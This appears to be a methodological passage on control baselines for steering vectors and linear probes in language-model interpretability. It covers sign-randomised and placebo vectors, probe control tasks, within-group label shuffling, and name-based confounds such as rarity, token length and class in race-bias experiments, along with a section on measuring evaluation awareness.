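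Rescaling causes this. With 100 identical pairs, the sign-randomised vectors are typically only a tenth as long as the real one, which is good evidence that the real pairs agree. A permutation test on lengths uses that evidence, but a steering test at equal doses removes the difference in length. Researchers can reasonably run both, since the first shows whether the groups differ consistently and the second shows whether the direction of the difference has an unusual effect.

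The assumption about arbitrary order also needs checking. In the sycophancy pairs, the truthful answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Even if the vector had clearly outperformed sign-randomised vectors, that result would not have shown whether it opposed sycophancy or just favoured "No".

After the main test, Luo and colleagues plotted the effect of each of the 960 null vectors against its cosine with the real steering vector. The two were strongly related, with a rank correlation of 0.94 within the sign-randomised family.

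| Average cosine with the real vector | Average effect, as a share of the real effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to the real one, an angle of about 73 degrees, had nearly three quarters of its effect. Beating isotropic vectors, which all have a cosine near zero, is therefore weak evidence that the real vector is *the* direction for an attribute, because many quite different directions would have beaten them too. The table mixes three families and comes from one behaviour at one layer, so the shape of the curve may not hold in other experiments.

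### Vectors that passed

The failure against sign-randomised vectors would be uninformative if no vector could pass the test, so Luo and colleagues ran positive controls with 512 items and 999 null vectors per family, in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. One vector was meant to make the model continue English text in French, an effect that is easy to produce and measure. Another was meant to make its text less toxic.

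The French vector passed every part of the test in both models, including the check for harm on individual items. The detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. As the researchers had predicted, the French vector had a wider margin than the detoxification vector in both models. The test can therefore be passed, but the three passes are fragile. None survived a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10, which conventionally means letting the odds of each sign differ from even by a tenth.

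The positive controls also randomised the signs differently. In each block of 16 pairs, exactly eight kept their sign and eight reversed it. A difference shared by all the pairs then cancels exactly, so these null vectors probably contained less of the target than those in the main test and were easier to beat. But the real vector, in which no sign is reversed, could never have come from this balanced family, so the argument that it is just another draw no longer holds exactly. The French result shows that a strong vector can pass the balanced version of the test, but it doesn't calibrate the version that the sycophancy vector failed.

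### Shuffled labels elsewhere

Raj also used sign-randomised vectors. Their average effect was close to zero, like that of the random vectors, but they were the hardest control for the real vector to exceed. It exceeded their 97.5th percentile at only 72.5% of the settings, and at 53% in Llama 3.1. It would explain both findings if half of the null vectors point along the real one and half point against it, because their effects would average out even though some were nearly as large as the real effect. A mean near zero therefore doesn't show that the individual effects of sign-randomised vectors are small, so papers should report the spread.

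Eftekharizadeh compared shuffled labels with covariance-matched vectors in a study of how models explain their answers. The prompt said an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the share of answers that matched that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned the hint in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions for which option the hint named, erased the activation's component along them, and measured how the start of the explanation changed.

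In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions predicted the hint's effect on activations with an R² of 0.95. Erasing them moved the output only 0.28% as much as naming a different option in the hint would have, but this was clearly more than covariance-matched vectors moved it. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels and refitted the directions by the same procedure, the refitted directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A researcher who used only the covariance-matched comparison would have concluded that the effect was specific to the hint.

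The 61% to 76% may mean that most of the effect comes from the fitting procedure and has little to do with the hint. Alternatively, the scrambled directions may still point partly along the real ones, as in the sycophancy experiment. Eftekharizadeh scrambled labels among several options instead of reversing signs, so A doesn't apply directly, but the cosines between real and scrambled directions would help distinguish these explanations.

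The same study also found that directions of equal length can give different doses when erased, because erasing removes only the activation's component along the direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled directions removed about as much as the real ones, but the covariance-matched ones removed about 1.9 times as much. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the specificity test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component instead of erasing it. But the real edits were roughly three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones, which could explain the pass. Ordinary steering avoids this problem because the edit is the added vector itself.

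Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a shuffle test when choosing which features to steer with. They searched about 32,000 features of Qwen3-1.7B for those most active when the model wrote about the philosophy of mind. With so many features, the largest difference between groups of texts would be large even by chance, so they shuffled the texts between groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. It averaged 1.43 and never came near the real maximum of 31.55. Their null distribution is probably too narrow, because they shuffled texts individually even though about 100 came from each of only 40 prompts, and texts from the same prompt are not independent. But the real maximum is 22 times the shuffled average, so it would probably still exceed chance if they shuffled whole prompts instead.

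They also suppressed three of these features at once and compared the result with 50 random directions that changed the length and angle of the activations by similar amounts. With the features suppressed, 7 of 72 texts kept their structure but were filled with invented codes, such as a soup recipe that called for "Vc. 100+". With random directions, this happened in 6 of 2,400 texts. The random directions still reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, and a simple detector of broken text flagged 8.5% of their outputs, compared with 4.2% for the three features. A single score for general damage would not have shown that the features and the random directions damaged the text in different ways.

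Random vectors alone also could not have ruled out that suppressing any three meaningful features has this effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed five other sets of three features, with pushes of about the same length, and none of the 360 texts contained the codes. This control is more like a placebo than a random vector is, because it still suppresses meaningful features and changes only which ones.

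Results can differ between models even when the vectors have the same length. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length. A placebo control that passes in Gemma is therefore little evidence that it would pass in Qwen.

### How close is the placebo to the real vector?

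Sign-randomised vectors still contain the race difference, with a random sign and size. A within-group placebo has the advantage of not containing it, as long as the two White-associated names used to build it suggest race equally strongly. The cosine between the placebo and the race vector helps to check this, and computing it takes one line of code and no further runs of the model.

For a fixed split of the White-associated names, the expected cosine is zero if race is absent from the placebo and the names' quirks are independent. The same names contribute to both vectors, but the race vector contains the average of all fifteen names' quirks, while the placebo contains the difference between seven of them and the other eight, and these two quantities are uncorrelated. The cosines from all 6,435 possible splits show how far the cosine typically is from zero.

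Suppose a placebo has a cosine of 0.5 with the race vector and flips half as many approvals at the same dose. It may do so because it contains a weak version of the race difference, but if the report omits the cosine, the result looks like evidence for token variation. The toy placebo almost pushed Emily over the boundary because its cosine with the race vector is 0.89.

To investigate, the researcher can remove the shared part from the placebo p,

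p′ = p − (p·u)u

where u is again the real vector scaled to length 1, then restore the dose and steer again. If p′ still flips many approvals, differences between names can change decisions without any help from the race vector's direction. If the flips disappear, they came through the shared part. That part could be race or anything else that varies both within and between the groups.

A cosine near zero has the opposite problem. The placebo then has almost no component along the race vector, but neither does an isotropic random vector, and the sycophancy experiment showed that many directions can outperform random vectors. The placebo is still the better control because it comes from names. But if the race vector outperforms it, that shows that the race vector's direction matters, though another direction might work as well.

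The most informative report would plot flip rates for many placebos against their cosines with the race vector, all at the same dose. Testing 200 splits in both directions on the 32 approved files would take 12,800 runs of a single letter each, plus some to match the doses. If placebos with moderate cosines flip nearly as many approvals as the race vector, the decision responds to a broad range of directions, and calling one of them the race direction would be premature.

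## What controls does a probe need?

A probe only reads activations, so dose and disruption are not a concern. But it learns from labelled examples, and it can learn to give correct answers from cues that have little to do with the attribute. If hundreds of training examples carry the name Emily and the label "White", the probe may have learned only to recognise that name.

### A random label for every word

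Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activation. There are 45 possible tags. For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "run" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Since nothing about language connects the words that share a random tag, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They then define

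selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the toy table from the beginning, the difference vector sorts all six names correctly by race. A control task could instead give one random label to Lakisha, Greg and Anne and another to Jamal, Keisha and Emily. The vector between those two groups' averages is (0.33, 0.33), and it puts Lakisha and Emily on the wrong side, for an accuracy of 67%. Nine splits of the names into two groups of three don't match race, and the average accuracy across them is 70%, counting a tie as half correct. The selectivity is therefore 30 points.

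The random label has to stay the same for every occurrence of a word. If each occurrence had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences, so control accuracy would be near chance whether or not the probe memorises words.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
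| The same network with far fewer units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it is also far better at memorising arbitrary labels, which could explain the gain.

Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly less than one on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. A probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. By accuracy alone, the second layer seems barely better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely more on recognising words, which is harder to do from the second layer.

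### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Rewarding selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing individual words is a large part of knowing a language.

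They also reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. If the question is how much information activations contain about a property, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They would keep the powerful probe and compare it with one that sees less. Their *gain* is

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where I is mutual information, T is the tag, R is the activation, and c(R) replaces the activation with a fixed vector for the word, whatever the sentence. In English, about 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag remain for a probe that sees the fixed vector, and 0.23 bits for one that sees the activation from BERT. The gain is 0.16 bits, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty to begin with. BERT beat the fixed vectors in only five of the eleven languages they tested.

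The disagreement is partly about which question a probe should answer. A powerful probe is suited to testing whether information is present at all, but it nearly always is, because different sentences almost never produce identical activations. Researchers who look for a direction usually want to know whether later layers can easily use the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a sensible question but say nobody has defined ease of extraction well. Until somebody does, a linear probe with a control seems a reasonable proxy.

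*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found a different problem. Hewitt and Liang assume that activations can't contain random labels, so success on the control task must come from the probe. If so, control accuracy should be about the same for any model. Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a copy with random weights, using two ordinary probes and a prompting method that puts 200 artificial tokens before the text and trains them so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

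| Method | Part of speech, GPT-2 | Control task, GPT-2 | Part of speech, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the network's weights were random, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. The two controls also support different conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.8, but it learned the least from the random network, which suggests that it adds little knowledge of its own.

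Hewitt and Liang's results show the same dependence in the opposite direction. Control accuracy (accuracy minus selectivity) is 75.7% for the untrained network and 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. Their untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, which probably made words easy to identify, whereas Li and colleagues randomised everything. A difference in selectivity between two models or layers may therefore come from how easily a probe can identify words.

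Selectivity can also take values that make little sense as a measure of what a model encodes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of a word's grammatical role. These properties depend on the rest of the sentence and are harder to predict than a random label fixed to the word. For other tasks, the training and test sets had no word sequences in common, so the random labels were unpredictable. The control scores were below zero on the scale used, so selectivity was higher than the real score.

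### Old names and new names

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict race on 1,000 loan files and tests it on 500 others that use the same thirty applicant names. A linear probe can learn almost any labelling of thirty names in 4,096 dimensions, so it will probably score close to 100% both on race and on a control task that gives each name a random label. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, will then be near zero even if the model represents race well.

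If the researcher tests on new names instead, the control accuracy will be about 50%, because a random label for Emily doesn't help predict the label for Claire. Selectivity is then just accuracy on the real task minus about 50 points. New names are still the better test, but the control task adds no information to it.

For names, high selectivity is weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest. They present selectivity as a baseline and take a high value to mean that the activations encode the property, but a probe might sort new names correctly by their spelling, for example because Lakisha and Keisha share an ending. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a suitable control, a classifier that uses only sequences of three to five characters from the text. If such a classifier sorted new names as well as the probe did, the probe's accuracy would be poor evidence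 that the model represents more than spelling. That result wouldn't prove that the probe relies on spelling, since the model could represent race as well.

### Shuffling within a group

Many papers now use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across all examples and retraining the probe. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes that sort the evidence given to a model into three classes. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels, depending on the model, and averaged 33.2% with shuffled labels, which is about chance. So the probes had found something correlated with the real labels. But shuffling the labels across all examples breaks their link to every property of the examples, including properties the researcher doesn't care about.

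Suppose 12 of the 15 Black-associated names are women's names, but only 3 of the 15 White-associated names are. A probe that detects only gender will classify 24 of the 30 names correctly, or 80%. If the researcher shuffles all the labels, its accuracy falls to about 50%, and the 30-point drop looks like evidence that the probe detects race. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels separately within each gender, 12 of the 15 women's names are still labeled "Black". The gender probe still scores about 80%, so the drop disappears.

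*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) describes shuffling within groups as the well-known way to test for a relationship while holding a third variable fixed. If that variable is continuous, like the frequency of a name, researchers commonly sort it into bins first. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) applied the method to machine-learning predictions. When there was a confounder, the scores after shuffling were centred away from chance, and the size of the shift informally indicated how much the confounder mattered.

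The shift isn't a clean estimate of the confounder's contribution, however. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) shows that the average covariance between a feature and the shuffled labels is

θ_XA θ_AY + θ_XY θ_AY²

In the example, A is gender, Y is race and X is a feature of the activation. The first term is gender's own contribution. The second is the part of race's real effect that remains after shuffling, because the shuffled labels still follow gender, and gender predicts race. The correlation between gender and race is 0.6, so a feature that depended on race alone would keep 0.6² = 36% of its covariance with the labels. Subtracting the shuffled result would therefore understate the effect of race. The method still gives a valid p-value if labels within each group are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

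### Position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used within-group shuffling for a probe that could have succeeded by reading position alone. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activation at every token of the reasoning. They then asked each question again, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced its last activation before the answer with one of the saved ones. If the answer was correct, they labelled the saved activation "recovering"; otherwise, they labelled it "failed". On average, 17% of the activations were recovering in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen.

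For each task, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the saved activation and tested it on questions not used in training. They report *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random recovering activation higher than a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning.

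One control gives every position a fixed random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task, with positions in place of words. Another control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes there.

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within position | Selectivity, within position |
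|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The random-label control measures how well a probe can identify positions. The shuffled-label control measures how much knowing the position helps with the actual task, which is what matters here. Knowing the position helps little, since success rates alone give an AUROC of only about 0.55. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgment task.

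Position is therefore a poor explanation for the results, but question difficulty could still explain them. The shuffle moves labels between questions, so it also breaks any link between the labels and how easy a question is. A probe that detected easy questions would pass this control, even on new questions. Shuffling labels within each question would test for that, because every question would keep its success rate.

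Shuffling can also show that the usual chance level is too low. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to count how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence, with eleven possible answers. Random guessing would be 9% accurate. Jiang shuffled the labels of whole sequences, so that each position received the label of the same position in another sequence, and control probes reached about 24%. The difference hardly matters here because the real probes reached 100%, but a probe with 25% accuracy would have seemed well above chance if compared only with 9%.

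### The wording of the prompt

The controls so far test a probe against different labels, but the wording of the prompts that define the two groups can matter just as much. Noël examined this for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it by computing a difference vector between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, then scoring how well the vector separates other prompts of the same two kinds.

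Noël wrote six framings for evaluation and six for ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. One evaluation framing describes a supervised trial with human monitors, and one ordinary-use framing describes a private everyday chat. Every pair surrounds the same task text, so the resulting directions can differ only because of the framings.

Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99. Directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of only 0.37. Agreement between halves of the data is therefore very weak evidence that another researcher's wording would give the same direction. Similarly, a race direction from the mortgage experiment could be almost identical across loan files and still change with the names or the wording of the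 prompt.

The choice of framings also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of evaluations. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across pairs of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With the supervised trial as the evaluation framing, the correlation was +0.94 when the contrast was an agent halfway through a job and −0.82 when it was the private chat.

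A correlation over only four models can easily be strongly positive or strongly negative by chance. Noël therefore recalculated the trends on separate halves of the scoring prompts. Across the 36 pairs, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples, so the trends are not just noise from the choice of scoring prompts. They could still depend on the particular models. Six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models also gave correlations of both signs, although 83% of those in OLMo-2 were positive.

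Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8%. A much larger part came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings rank the models differently. The reliability of a comparison between models is

Eρ² = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn))

where σ_m² is the variance between models, σ_mw² the variance from the interaction of model and framing, σ_mi² that from the interaction of model and scoring prompts, and σ_res² the rest. The number of framings is k, and the number of blocks of scoring prompts is n. A value of 1 would mean that the comparison reflects only stable differences between models. With one framing and one block, the value is 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Reaching the conventional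 0.80 would take about nine framings if the models differed as much as published scores imply, and Noël's own measurements suggest that they differ less.

### Why the floor is above chance

The usual score in this field is

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

A direction that carries no information has an average AUROC of 0.5, but its score is above zero because the score takes the absolute deviation from 0.5 and then the maximum over layers. Suppose the direction's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its median score at one layer is 0.034. Over ten independent layers, the median of the highest score is 0.092, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.59.

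*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a shuffled-label control for probes that predict whether medical answers are correct. The control's AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, which the paper describes as a collapse to near chance. At the best layer, however, it averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case. The probes with real labels scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so they still look informative, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with 0.488 suggests.

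The scoring prompts can further raise the baseline a probe has to beat. In Noël's data, the evaluation prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" and "write". Any direction that responds to format will therefore score well. Even random directions averaged an AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, because the two kinds of prompt differ in so many ways. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) crosses format with context to separate their effects.

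Noël measured how well randomised directions score against a published baseline, using vectors and prompts that Manek (2026) had released. Manek built each direction from 204 questions, each with two versions of the answer. Noël randomly flipped the sign of the difference between the two versions for each question, as in the sign-randomised steering vectors, then averaged the differences and scored the result. Manek's code contains two prompt formats and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both on four models. The randomised directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, exceeding them in two of the eight cases.

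One model scored two standard deviations above the floor with the first format, and two others did with the second, but none did with both. The smallest model's published score was 0.211, and its floor was 0.148 or 0.206 depending on the format, so whether the score is clearly above the floor depends on an unrecorded formatting choice.

As with steering vectors, reversing signs leaves some of the original direction in place when the pairs' differences point in similar directions, so the randomised directions are not quite content-free, although Noël calls them that. The score also doesn't depend on sign, so a direction nearly opposite to the real one scores as well as a close copy. This would be a serious problem for Noël's own framings, where a single task almost reproduces the full direction, but it is probably less serious for Manek's questions, where a direction from one question had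 a cosine of only 0.138 with the full one. Noël also tried random vectors that don't depend on the questions and change gradually from layer to layer, as real directions do. On Manek's data, these gave a floor indistinguishable from that of the randomised directions, which suggests that leftover content isn't the main reason the floor is so high.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probes with random directions. The probes separated evaluation prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, while random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer. A best-layer score should be compared with each random direction's score at its own best layer, because averaging over directions hides the high scores that a maximum would select. The random scores varied little at each layer, so the probes might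 well pass that test too.

They also found a case in which the sign matters. In Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, averaging over all the tokens of a prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers on the test benchmark. The probe separated the prompts, but in the opposite direction from the benchmarks used to set its threshold. A score that ignores sign would count this as a success, although a monitor built on the probe would label evaluations as ordinary use.

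### Published results after correction

Noël reanalysed two studies that disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with scale. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had reported that it increases with model size, with a correlation of +0.600 over 15 models. Noël estimated that 30% of the typical score comes from choosing the best layer. This part hardly changes with model size, so subtracting it only lowers the correlation to +0.561. Noël could not test the result against randomised directions, because that would have required the original prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

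Manek reported that the layer with the highest score shifts with model size. Noël found that several layers often score almost equally well, so the best one depends on which prompts are in the sample. Resampling the prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of the model's layers, and in one case across 83%. The best layer may really shift with size, but this method can't establish that. Jiang had the same problem with the bracket task, where two to four consecutive layers reached exactly 100%, so Jiang named the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum.

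Noël's percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold generally. The 0.8% comes from four models, and the same analysis attributes 3.2% of the variance to the model in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. Noël also chose the framings deliberately, so the ones researchers actually write might vary less. But the correlations from the two earlier studies both fall within the range from the 36 pairs, which suggests that the range is realistic. These results concern whether a score from one wording can be used to compare models, and they don't settle whether models recognise evaluations.

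### Deleting what the probe reads

Some researchers delete a probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model still performs its task. If performance doesn't change, they conclude that the model doesn't need the attribute. This assumes that the deletion removes the attribute, which Jiang tested by training a new probe afterward. In every case, the new probe recovered the original accuracy. In one network, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

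This happens because a model can store the same information more than once. If an activation is (y, y), a probe may read the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from it just as well. Jiang therefore kept deleting directions and retraining the probe, up to a limit of 100 directions, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten networks, while random deletion removed less than 4%.

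The bracket task is harder to interpret because its activations had only 128 dimensions, so deleting 100 random directions lowered performance by between 31% and 64% by itself. Deleting 32 directions gave a much clearer comparison for three of the five types of network. In the loan experiment, a researcher who deleted the race vector and saw no change in decisions would need the same two checks before concluding that the model ignores race: a new probe for race and a deletion of random directions.

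## What can a same-group control not rule out?

A within-group placebo removes everything that the names in a group have in common, and the race they suggest is only one of those things. The difference between the group averages is really a sum,

δ = δ_race + δ_rarity + δ_length + δ_class + …

and all of its terms drop out of a within-group comparison together.

Here are some invented approval rates for a model that responds strongly to rarity and weakly to race.

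| | Common name | Rare name |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated | 40% | 32% |
| Black-associated | 38% | 30% |

A same-group control cannot rule out a confound that differs between the groups. Suppose a researcher compares common White-associated names with rare Black-associated ones and finds a 10-point gap in approval rates, of which race accounts for 2 points and rarity for 8. A placebo comparison within either list finds no gap, because every name on a list has the same approval rate. The researcher could therefore wrongly attribute all 10 points to race. Repeating the placebo doesn't help, which is why the probability of the attribute could never rise above one half in the earlier Bayesian example.

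### Rare names and long names

Black and White parents in the United States choose names that differ in rarity. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, Fryer and Levitt (2003) studied the birth records of more than sixteen million children born in California between 1961 and 2000. The median Black child shared a first name with 23 other babies born in the state that year, and the median White child with 351, which is about 15 times as many, or nearly four doublings. These figures cover all names, and researchers tend to pick well-known ones, so the gap on a particular list may be smaller. Birth records are also only a proxy for how often a name appears in a model's training text.

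Rarity can distort many kinds of measurement. *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a model finds a sentence, for sentences that combine 400 first names with 730 descriptions such as "good at math". Because frequent names can shift a group's perplexity on every description, whatever stereotypes the model has learned, the paper adjusts each score by the group's average. It then reports how often the group that people stereotype with a description had the lowest score of the four groups. In Llama 3, the adjustment raised this share from 31.8% to 50.0%. The increase is hard to interpret because the printed formula multiplies by the ratio of the group's average to the overall average, but removing a group's general tendency would require dividing by it. Even a correct version would also remove any effect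 of race that is the same for every description.

Rare names also tend to take more tokens. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate token count from race and gender. They sorted names from US voter files by race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), gender, and number of tokens in BERT's tokeniser (one, two or three). They took up to 30 names from each of the 24 combinations, 686 in all.

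They then trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, changed the names in the questions, and supplied millions of wrong answers to see which ones would fool it. When the person in the question was called Nichelle, for instance, 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing the word "violent" fooled the model. They repeated this for 736 words, so each name has a profile of 736 rates, each showing how often wrong answers containing that word fooled the model.

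To compare two cells, An and Rudinger averaged three random profiles from each and assigned every name to the nearer average. If the model treated the two cells alike, the assignment would be right about half the time. It was right almost every time for nearly all pairs of cells, and a permutation test that shuffled whole names gave p-values below 0.001. Single-token Black women's names separated perfectly from single-token White women's names, so length can't explain that difference. The model also treated one-token and three-token Black women's names differently, which race can't explain. But the test could not distinguish the single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women.

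Race and length therefore each affect BERT's answers when the other is held fixed. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker. Because so many accuracies were close to 100%, the experiment can't show which property matters more.

Frequency could still explain the racial difference. An and Rudinger plotted name frequency and saw weak clustering, but they didn't hold frequency fixed. Single-token names were more frequent on average than longer ones in BERT's training data, but two single-token names can still differ a lot in frequency, so matching names on token length only partly controls for it.

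### What a name suggests about class

Fryer and Levitt found that distinctively Black names had little connection with social status in the 1960s. By the 1990s, these names were more common among the children of young, unmarried and less educated mothers in poorer neighbourhoods. The background measures together explained only about 9% of the variation in how distinctive Black children's names were. A name is therefore weak evidence about one person's background, but averaging over a list of names does not remove a small difference shared across the list.

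People infer class from names. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents thought people with Black-associated names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White-associated names. The gap in perceived class persisted when the survey listed a state university degree, and narrowed but did not close when it listed an Ivy League degree. By analogy, a name in a loan file may still suggest class even when the file states the person's income.

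Other researchers doubt that this matters for experiments on discrimination. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés. Those with white-associated names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-associated names, and they found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola tested whether people respond to such names only because of race. Crabtree and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people in these experiments don't react to signals of status.

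These findings are compatible. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys prompted people to think about class, whereas an employer reading a résumé may never think about it. Similarly, a probe may detect class in a model's activations even if the model's loan decisions don't depend on it.

Another reply is that class is part of what race signals. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of elements, some of which an experiment can change. If people discriminate partly because they associate Black people with lower status, then adjusting for class removes some of the effect under study. Crabtree and colleagues call this the "feature, not a bug" view. Researchers who see the link to class as a bug would look for names that suggest different races but the same class, which assumes that perceptions of race don't themselves cause perceptions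 of class. Crabtree and colleagues don't think either view is definitively correct.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that a name is a signal of race but not part of it. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but can change what buyers believe about its authenticity. Similarly, changing the name on a résumé is informative because names track race outside the experiment. The experimenter still needs a good argument that the names don't also differ in other information they convey, so Weinberger's account doesn't solve the class problem.

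In a model, whether it matters that race is confounded with class or name rarity depends on the claim. The cause matters little to the claim that a lender who used the model would reject more Black applicants. An and Rudinger say the same about token length, since bias caused by it might need a different technical fix but would do the same harm. But if the claim is that a direction represents race, class is a rival explanation. A direction for class would also respond to White-associated names that suggest a working-class background, and deleting it would change how the model treats applicants with those names.

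### Comparisons that separate race from rarity

Several designs can separate an attribute from a correlated one, provided that the researcher knows which one to suspect.

| Design | Example with names | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match the groups | Black- and White-associated names with equal frequency and the same number of tokens | Properties that nobody matched; a weaker racial signal in the names that remain |
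| Confound-matched placebo | Rare minus common White-associated names, with the same gap in rarity as the real lists | Other correlated attributes; rarity that matters more in one group |
| Cross the two | All four combinations of race and rarity | Attributes outside the design |
| Use another cue | "The applicant is Black" in place of a name | Associations that both cues share, such as class |

Matching by token count is the simplest option, but it restricts the choice of names. An and Rudinger found only 12 single-token Black women's names with the RoBERTa and GPT-2 tokenisers, but enough single-token White women's names to fill the quota of 30.

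Matching can also weaken the attribute being tested. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. Respondents said "Black" 91.8% of the time for the Black-associated names whose bearers had the least educated mothers, but only 59.5% of the time for those whose bearers had the most educated mothers. Choosing names from the second group to match on class therefore also reduces the difference in suggested race. If the effect on loan decisions then shrinks, the cause could be the smaller difference in either class or suggested race.

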